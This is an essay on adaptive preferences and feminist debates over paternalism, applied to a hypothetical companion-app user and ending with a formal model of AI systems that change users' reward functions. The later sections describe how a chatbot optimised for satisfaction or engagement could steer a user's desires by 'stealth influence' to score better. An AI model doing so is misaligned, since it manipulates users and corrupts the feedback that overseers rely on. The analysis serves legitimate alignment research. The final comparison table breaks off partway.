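# Deferring to users' desires when AI may have shaped them: the choice between paternalism and certifying manipulation

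## The two errors, and the ideas needed to understand them

What people want depends partly on their surroundings. People with few options may come to want little, and people under someone's steady influence may come to want whatever suits that person. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether such desires deserve the same respect as any others. Feminist critics have warned that calling a woman's desires distorted insults her agency and gives other people an excuse to overrule her. AI gives this argument a new form, because a chatbot that talks with someone every day can change what she wants, and its designers must decide how it should treat those wants. If the chatbot sets them aside for her own good, it treats her as a child, but if it goes along with them, it may be serving a desire that it created, and her satisfaction will seem to show that it served her well.

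Mara, an invented user, moves to a new city to care for a parent and starts using a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. Six months later she prefers evenings with the app to evenings with friends. She isn't distressed, and nobody has forced her into anything. Her story is plausible, since *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) counts emotional dependence on AI therapists and AI romantic partners among the ways AI systems help form what people want. Mara's preference is an AI-cultivated desire if she would not have it, or would hold it less strongly, without the app's sustained influence.

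### Adaptive preferences

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1982), used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify the arrangement that caused it. Elster called this process adaptive preference formation. It happens "behind my back", as he put it, and relieves the frustration of a want that can't be satisfied.

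Elster distinguished adaptation from other ways that people's wants change. A farm worker who moves to the city and grows to like it may have learned what city life offers, or may simply have got used to it. Elster's test is to imagine sending him back. He should still prefer the city if his preference rests on learning, but the preference should reverse again if he had only adapted. The test is rough, because addictions can be hard to reverse too. Elster also distinguished adaptation from what he called character planning, in which a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately tries to want something else. Mara would report the same preference for quiet evenings whether she had discovered that she likes them, decided to need less company while her parent is ill, or adapted without noticing.

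Elster also tentatively proposed a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of options open to a person before and after some change, and suppose that each time she ranks all the options, including those she can't have. Her preferences fail the condition if, for some pair x and y, she strictly prefers x to y under S₁ and y to x under S₂. A fox who has lost the grapes may stop caring about them, but that gives him no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. If Mara used to prefer friends to chatbots and now prefers the reverse, her preferences fail. But so would those of anyone who tried a companion app and was surprised to like it better, so failing the condition is only a warning sign. The larger gap, which Elster acknowledged, is that he could list many processes that make a want less than autonomous, but could not say that a want produced by none of them is therefore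 the person's own.

The economist Amartya Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) discusses people who are deprived all their lives. They may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or resigned. It makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and to limit their desires to what seems feasible, which prevents disappointment. But their hardship then barely shows up in any measure of happiness or satisfied desire. Sen insisted that an underfed or overworked person is deprived whatever those measures show.

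Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), takes an example from Amartya Sen's work. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5% of the widows called it "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6% of the widowers. This difference indicates adaptation only if the widows were in fact no healthier. Nussbaum bases that on the general fact that Indian widows tend to have poor health and nutrition, not on examinations of the women surveyed. The gap is large enough that the survey is still suggestive evidence.

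The philosopher Nussbaum used such cases to argue against the idea that politics should measure people's welfare by their satisfied desires. One woman she writes about, Jayamma, did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay and with no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. If every existing preference counts equally, a position Nussbaum calls subjective welfarism, then nothing at the kiln needs to be put right. Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that people's desires hardly matter once there is a good independent argument about what is valuable. She describes people as "active and striving beings" and thinks the fact that they desire something should carry some weight. For instance, she gives weight to what happened in a village in Andhra Pradesh where malnourished women without clean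 water had not complained. After a government programme they began to protest, and they would not choose to go back to living as before.

Nussbaum also thinks that Elster condemns too much. Children give up wanting to fly, and short adults give up wanting to be basketball stars. Both fit Elster's description of sour grapes, yet people are usually better off for having given up these desires. Distinguishing the short adult from Jayamma requires saying which things people are entitled to, and Nussbaum does so with a list of central human capabilities. Other theorists use other criteria. Serene Khader, for example, considers whether a preference is bad for the person's flourishing. The definitions share only the idea that an adaptive preference is a desire that bad or narrow circumstances have shaped and that one should not take at face value.

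Undoing an adaptation can hurt. Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution, which on one telling raised people's wants faster than their means and left them more frustrated. He thought such a change could still be a gain, because autonomy sometimes outweighs contentment, and he did not want social problems solved with "vast doses of tranquillisers". If Mara has no friends nearby, reawakening her wish for human company will at first make her lonely.

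### Adaptation and manipulation

Elster distinguished adaptation, which happens inside the person, from manipulation, in which somebody else works on her wants. He was answering the political theorist Steven Lukes, who had suggested that the supreme form of power is to make people desire what you want them to desire. Elster granted that contented subjects suit their rulers but denied that this explains the contentment. He thought subjects adapt because permanent frustration would be unbearable. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he added that rulers can instil such attitudes only as a by-product of how they behave, not deliberately. But he agreed that a person's wants are not fully autonomous when others have conditioned them.

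Both processes make a desire suspect, but the remedy for adaptation is to give the person more options, while the remedy for manipulation is for the manipulator to stop. An AI-cultivated desire may involve both at once. Mara's move made it harder to see her old friends, and wanting their company less made that easier to bear. Meanwhile, the app was there every night and may have encouraged her to stay in. Her adaptation would make her more receptive to the app, which would in turn make it easier for her to adapt.

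Veyne's point about clumsy rulers is only partly reassuring here. A king could not observe how each speech affected each subject, whereas a company can record how every user responds to every message and adjust the next one. No one at the company needs to intend for Mara to lose interest in her friends, because software that developers tune for longer conversations could produce that result by trial and error. That process fits neither Elster's picture of a mind soothing itself nor the ordinary picture of a schemer.

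Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving her reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Many desires that AI cultivates don't involve manipulation. For example, someone might come to love Portuguese through an AI language tutor, which is no cause for worry.

### Paternalism, deference and autonomy

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, or withholding what she asks for, for her own good and against her will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives these conditions: an act or omission interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote her welfare, interests or values. A company that caps Mara's sessions to save on computing costs isn't being paternalistic, because its motive isn't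 her good. An app that declines to chat after ten o'clock for her sake may well be, since omissions count. An app that quietly makes itself duller in the evenings to get her out of the house may be too, even if she never notices, because the analysis requires a lack of consent rather than an objection.

For software, it makes sense to define paternalism broadly enough to include withholding something the user has no right to, because refusing and redirecting are most of what a chatbot can do to anybody. On a narrower definition, withholding the app's company from Mara might not count, since she has no right to it and so arguably loses no liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not settle a similar case, in which a father doubts that one child can handle money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage.

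Some paternalism is easy to accept. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and there is no time to warn him or no shared language to do it in. A soft paternalist will hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him cross if he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "hard" for the view that one may sometimes stop him even if he knows about the damage. Khader uses "hard" for paternalism that attaches serious disadvantages to the course a person has chosen, which is a more useful definition for AI.

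The alternative is to defer to Mara, which means treating her present desires as settling what should be done for her. The usual reason for deferring is respect for autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. Respecting autonomy protects Mara from people who think they know better, but by this description a manipulated desire may not be an exercise of autonomy. Someone can doubt that one of Mara's desires is autonomous and still accept that she is an autonomous adult in general, just as a smoker can be autonomous in general and still lack control over smoking.

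Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own, and their answers fall into two groups. The groups differ on cases like Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, a stock example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. She wears what her husband likes, moves for his job, and ranks her own interests below his, without any sign of inner conflict.

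On a procedural account of autonomy, a person's desires are autonomous if she formed or endorsed them in the right way, whatever they are desires for. A woman's deference is therefore her own if she has reflected properly and stands by it. Many feminists like this neutrality because it doesn't require women to want what feminists want. In the simplest versions, autonomy depends only on how a person's present desires fit together. The standard worry about these versions is that a desire could qualify as autonomous even if a hypnotist had implanted both the desire and the person's endorsement of it.

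On a substantive account of autonomy, some desires, beliefs or social conditions rule out autonomy no matter how much the person reflects. Strong versions exclude certain desires outright, such as a desire to be subservient. Weaker versions allow any desire but require attitudes like self-respect. On a procedural account, whether Mara's preference for the app is autonomous would depend on how she came to have it and whether she stands by it. On a substantive account, it might also depend on whether she thinks herself unworthy of human company, or whether she had any real alternative.

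### Two ways of getting it wrong

Anyone deciding how to treat Mara's preference can make two mistakes. Wrongful discounting is setting aside a desire that is the person's own. Wrongful certification is treating a manipulated desire as the person's own.

Suppose an app's designers can observe only what users say and do. They could adopt a strict rule that counts a desire as the user's own only if she can explain where it came from. This would catch some manipulated desires but also reject many ordinary ones, since few people can say where they got their taste in music. A lenient rule that accepts any desire a user states calmly would reject fewer ordinary desires but accept more manipulated ones. If the evidence stays the same, changing how strict the rule is reduces one error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both.

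Nussbaum describes the two extreme positions on how far to defer to people's desires, although she was writing about constitutional principles, not chatbots. Subjective welfarism never discounts a desire, so it accepts every manipulated one. Platonism gives desires no weight in justifying anything, so it ignores people's own wishes as well as the manipulated ones.

Research on AI has run into the same difficulty. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes how a chatbot that does what vulnerable users ask may enable harm, while one that overrides them undermines their autonomy and erodes their trust. It adds that too much restriction leads people to leave or find a way around the restrictions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is, but it leaves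 both questions open. A company that profits from how Mara spends her evenings also has a financial incentive to judge her preference authentic.

### What can vary in Mara's case

Whether either error has occurred depends on facts not yet given, such as whether Mara could easily have seen friends. Elster argued that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it and free not to do it, and knows this, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. If Mara has friends ten minutes away who keep inviting her, her preference isn't sour grapes, though Elster admitted that it could still have some other disreputable cause. If everyone she knows lives a day's drive away, there is reason to suspect that her preference adapted to her situation, but she might have preferred the quiet anyway.

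Another question is whether the app steered her. It may have only answered when she wrote, or it may have messaged her at six every evening, using a warmer tone when she cancelled plans and a cooler one when she mentioned a friend. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) calls the second pattern stealth influence. It can work through framing, ordering, warmth and repetition alone, without false statements, and people don't defend themselves against it because it feels like care.

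The last fact is whether she knows the app steered her. If she doesn't, an observer can learn little from her saying "yes, this is what I want", and *Situating Vulnerability* concludes that surface consent is no evidence of autonomy. Since she can only know about steering that took place, the facts combine into six versions of Mara. In two of them, the error to avoid is fairly clear. If her friends are nearby and the app didn't steer her, overruling her would be wrongful discounting. If her friends are far away and the app steered her without her knowledge, taking her word would very likely be wrongful certification. A Mara who has learned exactly what the app did and still has the same preference is much harder to judge. Her knowledge may have made the preference her own, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about manipulated people in general, her judgement of the desire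 may be as tainted as the desire.

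## Why feminist critics object to diagnosing other people's desires

An observer who decides that a woman's judgement is tainted can dismiss anything she says in her own defence. If she says she is content, the observer can answer that a person with adapted desires would say the same. Feminist philosophers distrust this reasoning partly because of its history. Serene Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, recalls that Kant, who made autonomy central to liberal thought, believed that women were incapable of it. She finds something similar in present-day writers on poor countries, who say that girls drop out of school because they can't imagine a different future. If those writers are right, outsiders need to correct the girls' view of themselves and have little reason to ask them anything.

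### Prisoners and dupes

The philosopher Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) describes two stereotypes that distort how Western feminists think about women elsewhere. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows her community's customs only because others force her to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" follows them because she has absorbed them completely. A feminist who imagines a prisoner assumes that the other woman feels exactly as she would, and one who imagines a dupe assumes that the other woman's mind is nothing like her own. Both stereotypes overlook women who dislike one part of a custom and value another.

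Narayan compares the stereotypes with what veiled women say. Her example is the Pirzada women, whose families look after a Sufi shrine near Delhi. Patricia Jeffery studied the community in *Frogs in a Well*, which Chowdhury reviews in *Trapped in the darkness of purdah*. The women complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and that they look like water buffaloes in it. They know that seclusion has limited their schooling, and "frogs in a well" is their own joke about how little they see of the world. But many would feel uncomfortable without the burqa, which is part of who they are. Others like being able to slip off to the cinema and pass their husbands in the street unrecognised. They also care about their reputations and their elders' approval, and they depend partly on income from the shrine, whose appeal depends on the women's visible purity.

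Narayan concludes that when such a woman veils, she is choosing a bundle of things. She wants only some of them but lacks the power to separate them from the rest. Narayan borrows the phrase "bargaining with patriarchy" for this. An outsider who sees only the veil can't tell which parts she wants.

This is good evidence against diagnosing a desire from a custom alone, but weaker evidence that the women's desires have not adapted. A woman can joke about her burqa and still have given up wanting things she believes she can't have. Narayan also grants that people may see blatant oppression more clearly than subtle oppression, so the clear-sightedness she describes is most likely where the pressure is obvious.

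Narayan also objects to who gets diagnosed. Lemay (2020) points out in *Erreur de diagnostic* that Narayan thinks Western feminists exaggerate the constraints on women in other cultures and overlook those on women at home. Lemay also cites the philosopher Alison Jaggar among the critics of this one-sided concern, in which only women in rich countries seem to have the luxury of worrying about women elsewhere.

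Instead of diagnosis, Narayan proposes a "thin" test of autonomy. An adult's choice is autonomous if she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. Strong social pressure doesn't disqualify the choice, even if she has only one morally acceptable option. The test is meant to settle when a state may use force. Narayan opposes both compulsory veiling and compulsory unveiling, and asks readers to imagine police in their own country chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while scrubbing their faces.

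Defenders of the diagnosis think this test is too easy to pass. Natalie Stoljar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminism and autonomy, discusses an eighteen-year-old who does well at university and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, makeup and body. Nobody coerces her and she has no impairment, so she passes Narayan's test, even though she seems to have taken her sense of worth from the fashion industry. But Stoljar allows that an undemanding test may be the right one for relations between citizens and the state. She and Narayan can agree that the police should leave the student alone while disagreeing about whether her desire for the right look is her own.

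### From "not autonomous" to "fit to be overruled"

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, criticises theories that treat decent social conditions as part of autonomy itself, not just as something that helps people develop it. Marina Oshana, who holds such a theory, compares two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process. One of them lives in a society that offers her no way out, and Oshana considers her less autonomous for that reason.

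Khader's objection starts from what the concept of autonomy is for. Its distinctive job in moral and political philosophy is to limit paternalism. A doctor defers to a patient about her treatment because the decision is the patient's own. Combined with a theory like Oshana's, this leads to trouble:

1. People are entitled to run their own lives because they are autonomous.
2. Autonomy consists partly in living under decent social conditions.
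3. Oppressed people, by definition, lack those conditions.
4. So oppressed people are less entitled to run their own lives than the people who oppress them.

Khader finds the conclusion unacceptable, so she rejects the second premise. She adds that if opportunities are part of autonomy, forcing an unwanted opportunity on someone can count as making her more autonomous. Respect for autonomy would then no longer be a clear reason not to force her.

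Substantive accounts of autonomy raise a similar problem less directly. A society that ranks women below men will teach more women than men to think little of themselves, so more women will fail a test of autonomy that requires self-respect. Khader compares a girl who has learned that women shouldn't earn an income with a boy who has learned that he should earn one because he is a boy. Both have absorbed a norm about gender, and Khader thinks it strange to single out the girl as lacking autonomy.

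Stoljar has replied that her kind of theory calls for expanding women's options rather than forcing their choices. In her view, women need the "freedom to do otherwise" than oppressive norms require, and may then choose as they like. Rosa Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* similarly sets requirements for the options a person has, but not for what she ends up preferring. Khader doubts that such theories can require only options. She asks why having an opportunity should make someone autonomous unless using it is part of an autonomous life. If autonomy depends on using the opportunity, the theory needs some other reason not to push people into using it.

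She also points out that some opportunities exist only if everyone has to cooperate, such as the chance to live without rubella, which depends on compulsory vaccination. Clare Chambers, a feminist philosopher who accepts more paternalism than most, has applied this reasoning to cosmetic surgery. According to Khader, Chambers supports a ban on breast implants because it may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts, an expectation that no woman can remove by refusing surgery herself.

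Stoljar and others reply differently, arguing that calling a desire non-autonomous isn't disrespectful in itself. This seems logically right. The four-step argument depends on its first premise, which one could drop while holding that competent adults may run their own lives whether or not each of their desires is autonomous. Catriona Mackenzie does something like this when she bases people's right against coercion on rationality rather than autonomy.

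Khader considers this an ad hoc repair, and much of her case is about how people use the word "autonomy" in practice. She quotes the editors of a book on autonomy, who report that some readers of relational theories infer that women's "bad" choices need not be respected. Oshana herself writes that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to preserve a person's autonomy. These examples show that people do draw the inference, but not how often, or whether a different definition would stop them. Khader's argument gives reasons for choosing one concept of autonomy over another based on what happens to people when others apply it, but it doesn't establish that any particular woman's desire is her own.

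### Four reasons for caution

Khader doesn't think interference is always wrong in itself, and she agrees with other feminists that liberals have sometimes made a fetish of non-interference. She worries that hard paternalism, in her sense of the term, often leaves oppressed people worse off. She has four main reasons.

**Real stakes** is Narayan's term for what a person stands to lose if an arrangement that also harms her is taken away. Closing the shrine might weaken the norm of female purity, but the Pirzada women would lose income, and nothing is likely to replace it soon. Khader's own example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of color who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and hides her irritation at work. These habits help her get better cases and make colleagues less likely to stereotype her as hostile, but they may also reinforce the expectations that burden her. Even when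 all the options are bad, the best one can be worth a lot to the person choosing it. Lydia may also have come to enjoy some of these habits.

People who live under an unjust arrangement usually know better than reformers how a change would affect them. An apparent mistake about their own interests may be an accurate prediction of those effects. For example, a development agency may think girls leave school because they have low aspirations, when they are escaping violence in the classroom, and often the agency can only find this out by asking them.

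A measure that weakens one kind of oppression can strengthen another. Restricting beauty practices might reduce the sexism disabled women face but take away one of their ways of resisting a culture that treats them as sexless. The restriction could also reinforce the view that women are too silly to make their own decisions, and it would let people who already have power over them make more of those decisions.

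When women oppose a reform meant to help them, their reasons can show reformers what is wrong with it. Reformers who attribute the opposition to distorted desires will never learn those reasons. Their reform may also fail in practice. Khader argues that people are less likely to support changes that require them to give up a great deal.

Chambers's argument about collective action is the most serious challenge to the first of these reasons. How much Lydia would lose by not straightening her hair depends on what everyone else does. If nobody could straighten their hair, she would lose less by leaving hers alone, so what she would lose now may be a poor guide to how she would fare after a ban. Khader agrees that changing a norm takes coordination, and accepts that losses to people who have internalised a norm aren't a decisive reason against changing it. But the harms of a ban come first, and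 its benefits depend on the norm changing. A ban on implants would leave other ways of judging women by their bodies, and those who had relied on implants would be worse off in the meantime.

### The girl who leaves school to marry

In her essay for *The Philosopher*, Khader describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents have proposed. Where she lives, girls who finish school can't find decent jobs, while marriage offers some economic security. She may dream of a career, but she can't create jobs or end her own poverty, and she would lose too much by refusing the match in protest.

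Khader thinks that theories which make good social conditions part of autonomy go wrong about this girl in three ways. They give outsiders little reason to ask why she is leaving, because her decision already counts as not really hers. They imply that stopping the marriage would make her more able to do what she wants, since staying in school counts as an opportunity and opportunities count as autonomy. Her actual wish then carries no weight of its own. They also obscure the fact that a bad opportunity can be valuable when the others are worse. Khader thinks it may make sense to take the marriage away only if something realistic replaces it and the girl can see that it does.

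The right response depends on facts that the diagnosis leaves out. If girls are leaving school because teachers or classmates attack them, a campaign to raise their aspirations does not address the cause, and forcing them back could be disastrous. If they are leaving because there are no jobs, the remedy is to create jobs. Khader mentions programmes that denied microcredit to girls who had left school, which punished them for a decision that may have been sensible.

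Critics accuse this position of quietism, or leaving injustice alone. Khader answers that feminists should want to end the practice of girls leaving school early, and can condemn it without overruling this girl, because an arrangement can be unjust even if everyone who goes along with it is thinking clearly. She suggests that feminists who see a wrong only when it damages someone's autonomy have reduced their moral vocabulary to something like libertarianism.

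The girl's age makes the example harder than Khader's discussion suggests. Many people who oppose paternalism towards adults accept it towards children, and Narayan's thin test applies only to adults. An official could agree with Khader about the girl's reasoning and still hold that nobody should marry at fifteen, but would need to know what the girl will live on if the wedding doesn't happen.

### Distorted wants or bad options?

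Harriet Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most of the standard examples aren't adaptive preferences. She separates desire from preference. She reads Nussbaum and Elster as discussing desires in the sense of felt cravings that cause frustration when unmet. A preference, on her account, is a disposition to choose one thing over another after proper thought and with all the relevant information. People can therefore prefer things they don't crave, or have never heard of. Someone might study Spanish although she would have preferred Sanskrit, because she doesn't know that Sanskrit exists.

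Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker whom Nussbaum describes, looks different on this account. Baber suggests that she ranks her possibilities like this:

1. A better job, without feeling angry or frustrated.
2. Her present job, without feeling angry or frustrated.
3. Her present job, with those feelings.

A better job isn't available, so Jayamma sensibly settles for the kiln. Her calm doesn't show that she prefers it to a better job. Another of Nussbaum's subjects, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she believed she would otherwise be homeless. When her own family unexpectedly took her in, she chose a home without beatings. Baber thinks Vasanti's preferences stayed the same and she only learned that she had a better option. Baber contrasts her with the bank employees taken hostage in Stockholm in 1973, whose preferences did change. They grew attached to their captors,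 rejected help from officials, and didn't readily take the chance to escape.

Baber calls the usual diagnosis "patronizing and insulting", because it suggests that poverty has damaged women's minds and that they need consciousness-raising to repair the damage. She thinks they need money and public goods such as roads, electricity and policing.

She also accuses Nussbaum of inventing Jayamma's inner monologue without ever discussing rights or personhood with her. Jaggar has questioned how Nussbaum justifies her list of central capabilities. One risk is circularity. Nussbaum supports the list partly by appealing to what women want once they have seen alternatives, as in the Andhra Pradesh village where women began to demand clean water. But if a theorist uses the list to decide which desires are deformed, the remaining desires can't give the list much independent support.

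Baber's own reading is also partly guesswork. She is surely right that the villagers were unlikely to have turned down clean water before the government programme. But they might have been indifferent to some of the other things they later demanded, and their protests would look the same whether the programme had informed them or changed what they wanted. Baber also cites figures showing that the share of Nigerian women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She suggests that many women who accept it in surveys are reporting local rules, and start to separate those rules from their own views when they learn how other people live. But the drop would also fit a real change in values.

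Anita Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, had already argued that information is not enough, because a woman could know all the facts, have no psychological disorder, and still want to be subservient. Superson adds a condition drawn from Kant, that such a desire is irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. Susan Babbitt similarly argues that the Deferential Wife would choose deference even with full information and a vivid grasp of the alternatives, because she understands herself partly as inferior to men.

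Baber concedes that some fully informed women may prefer to live under a code that subordinates them, though she thinks they are fewer than surveys suggest. Her theory implies that such a woman is better off getting what she prefers. Superson's condition would set the preference aside, but it would also hold her to a standard she may reject. Giving the woman more information can't settle this disagreement, because both sides assume she is already fully informed.

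### Women who train their own desires

Vasanti and the girl who marries would both take a better deal if they could get one, but some women would turn down what most feminists regard as a better deal. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood spent two years in the 1990s with women in Cairo who met in mosques to teach one another Islamic scripture and conduct. They were trying to become more modest, patient and humble. In *Feminist Theory, Embodiment, and the Docile Agent*, Mahmood (2001) objects to scholars who look for hidden resistance in such lives, or who explain the veil by its usefulness against harassment on buses. Many veiled women say they veil out of piety, and these explanations replace their reason with the scholar's. The objection also applies to some accounts of veiling as bargaining, although Narayan reports women who value the burqa for itself.

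One of the women, Amal, was confident and outspoken, and had thought it would be hypocritical to act shy when she didn't feel shy. After reading a verse of the Quran, she decided that she should act shy anyway and that the feeling would follow. Her friend Nama said that the veil likewise embarrasses a woman at first, but that she later feels uncomfortable without it. Mahmood compares this to a pianist who submits to years of sometimes painful practice to play well. She concludes that agency is a capacity to act, not just to resist domination, and that training can create it, even training in obedience.

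Amal's shyness is a problem for anyone who treats trained desires as suspect. She deliberately set out to acquire it and knew how she had done so, much as in Elster's character planning. But Amal's circle chose their discipline, and some of them had to fight their families for it, so we can learn little from their example about a desire that somebody else has cultivated in a person without her knowledge.

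Mahmood's account of another woman, Nadia, shows that an outsider can mistake a submissive virtue for a failure to see injustice. Nadia had married at thirty-four, late by Egyptian standards, and she described clearly how unfairly people treat single women. They act as if a single woman had a disease, she said, even though custom forbids her to propose. Her advice was to practise *sabr*, enduring hardship without complaint. She valued it mainly because it was right before God, and only secondarily for any relief it brought. Sana, a secular professional, saw the same injustice but called *sabr* passive and recommended self-esteem instead. Mahmood notes that neither woman was in a position to reform Egyptian marriage, and that patience held Nadia back no more than self-esteem helped Sana.

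Ranjoo Seodu Herr, in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, argues that feminist theories of autonomy can't make sense of Islamist women, because the standard in those theories is self-government, while the women aim at moral perfection. Her criticism covers even Andrea Westlund's fairly permissive theory, which requires only that a woman be disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Lemay is more moderate. She takes Mahmood's fieldwork seriously but defends a weak universalism that would keep the concept of adaptive preference. By her account, most critics object less to the concept than to the criteria people use to apply it.

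### How much the critics would defer

Almost none of these critics thinks people should get whatever they currently want. Khader, who judges preferences by the person's flourishing, wrote in 2011, in a passage that Baber quotes, that people can have preferences "it seems morally questionable to fulfill". Narayan wants the state to protect women from coerced compliance and to widen their access to education and jobs. Mahmood denies that she endorses the practices she describes or has given up judging them. She asks critics to understand what a practice means to the women who follow it before they judge it, and to accept that their own views may change as a result.

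Baber comes closest to full deference in theory. On her account, only the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself, and autonomy matters only as a means to it. But she means informed preferences, and she accepts that people can be wrong about their own. Anyone acting on her theory would often have to estimate what a person would choose if she knew more, and that estimate is an outside judgement. Narayan defers more in practice, at least about state force. She thinks the state should leave alone any choice that a competent adult makes without literal coercion, however the adult came to want it. This rule limits state force but doesn't oblige anyone to supply what the adult asks for.

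## How AI systems change what their users want

The husbands, families and employers in these examples influenced what women wanted, but nobody graded them on how satisfied the women said they were. Developers often grade AI systems this way. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and companies track how long users stay and how often they return. A system can raise such a score by giving people more of what they want, or by getting them to want something it can easily supply. A chatbot can't come to dinner with Mara, but it can always talk to her, so she becomes easier to satisfy once she wants to talk to it instead.

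### A model in which desires can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put this problem into mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often describe a learning system with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system takes an action a in a state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score. R never changes, so if R stands for what someone wants, the method assumes that her wants never change.

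Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each one, θ, covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value of a step as judged by someone in cognitive state θ.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.

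An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same experience can have two values, depending on which preferences (θ) are used to judge it. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later showing scores +100. Under Bob's original preferences, the system should never show him conspiracy theories, while under his new ones it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

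In the model, a system has influenced someone if her cognitive states, written θ, unfold differently under its policy than they would have if it had done nothing. The test for an AI-cultivated desire makes much the same comparison. This comparison doesn't separate good influence from bad, and because θ includes beliefs, the model doesn't separate learning from manipulation either. Vasanti found out that her family would take her in, while the Stockholm hostages grew attached to their captors, but the model would represent both simply as changes in θ.

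### Mara's ten weeks

Suppose Mara has one free evening a week for ten weeks. By her old desires, an evening with friends is worth 6 and one with the app is worth 3. By the new desires she could develop, an evening with friends is worth 2 and one with the app is worth 9. If the app supports her friendships, for instance by reminding her of birthdays, her desires stay as they are. If it instead uses the first evening to steer her towards staying in, she develops the new desires and spends the other nine evenings with the app.

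| Plan | By her desires at each moment | By her first desires | By her last desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks of friends | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| One week of steering, nine of app use | 3 + (9 × 9) = 84 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

Carroll and colleagues define real-time reward as the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all the steps, with each step scored by Mara's desires at that moment. Initial reward replaces θₜ with θ₀, her cognitive state at the start, and final reward replaces it with θ_H, her cognitive state after the last of H steps. A system that maximises real-time or final reward will steer Mara, and one that maximises initial reward will support her friendships.

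If someone asks Mara in week ten how satisfied she is with her evenings, she can honestly answer 9, and the app doesn't have to lie to get that score. She would have answered 6 if the app had supported her friendships.

If the plans are scored by the desires Mara has at each moment, steering her scores 3 + 9(n − 1) over n weeks, while supporting her friendships scores 6n. The plans tie at two weeks, and steering is ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of desires and no way back from the second. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. If the plans are scored by Mara's last desires instead, steering scores higher even over a single week, by 9 to 6.

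One can object to adding the 3 and the 9s, because the sum assumes that a point means the same whether it is scored by her old desires or her new ones, and it isn't obvious what could make that true. Without this assumption, the 84 means very little. But the assumption is hard to avoid in practice, since a company that averages satisfaction ratings over several months is already making it.

The numbers also leave out what kind of change Mara went through, which most people would want to know. Suppose the evenings with friends were evenings on the sofa, and the app were a running club. Mara at first prefers the sofa, but after a week of nagging she comes to love running. The totals are again 84, 30 and 90, but few people would call her a victim. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed so that the influence seems welcome while the mathematics stays the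 same. So the right objective can't always be read off the model, and someone has to judge what kind of change took place.

### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. They find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

| Objective | Desires that count | Result for Mara | Main weakness |
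|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each step | Steering, 84 to 60 | Rewards changing her so that she is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Steering, 90 to 60 | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Friends, 60 to 30 | Holds her to desires she may have good reason to give up |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the AI | Friends, if her desires would have stayed the same | Can't help her improve on the way she would have changed anyway |
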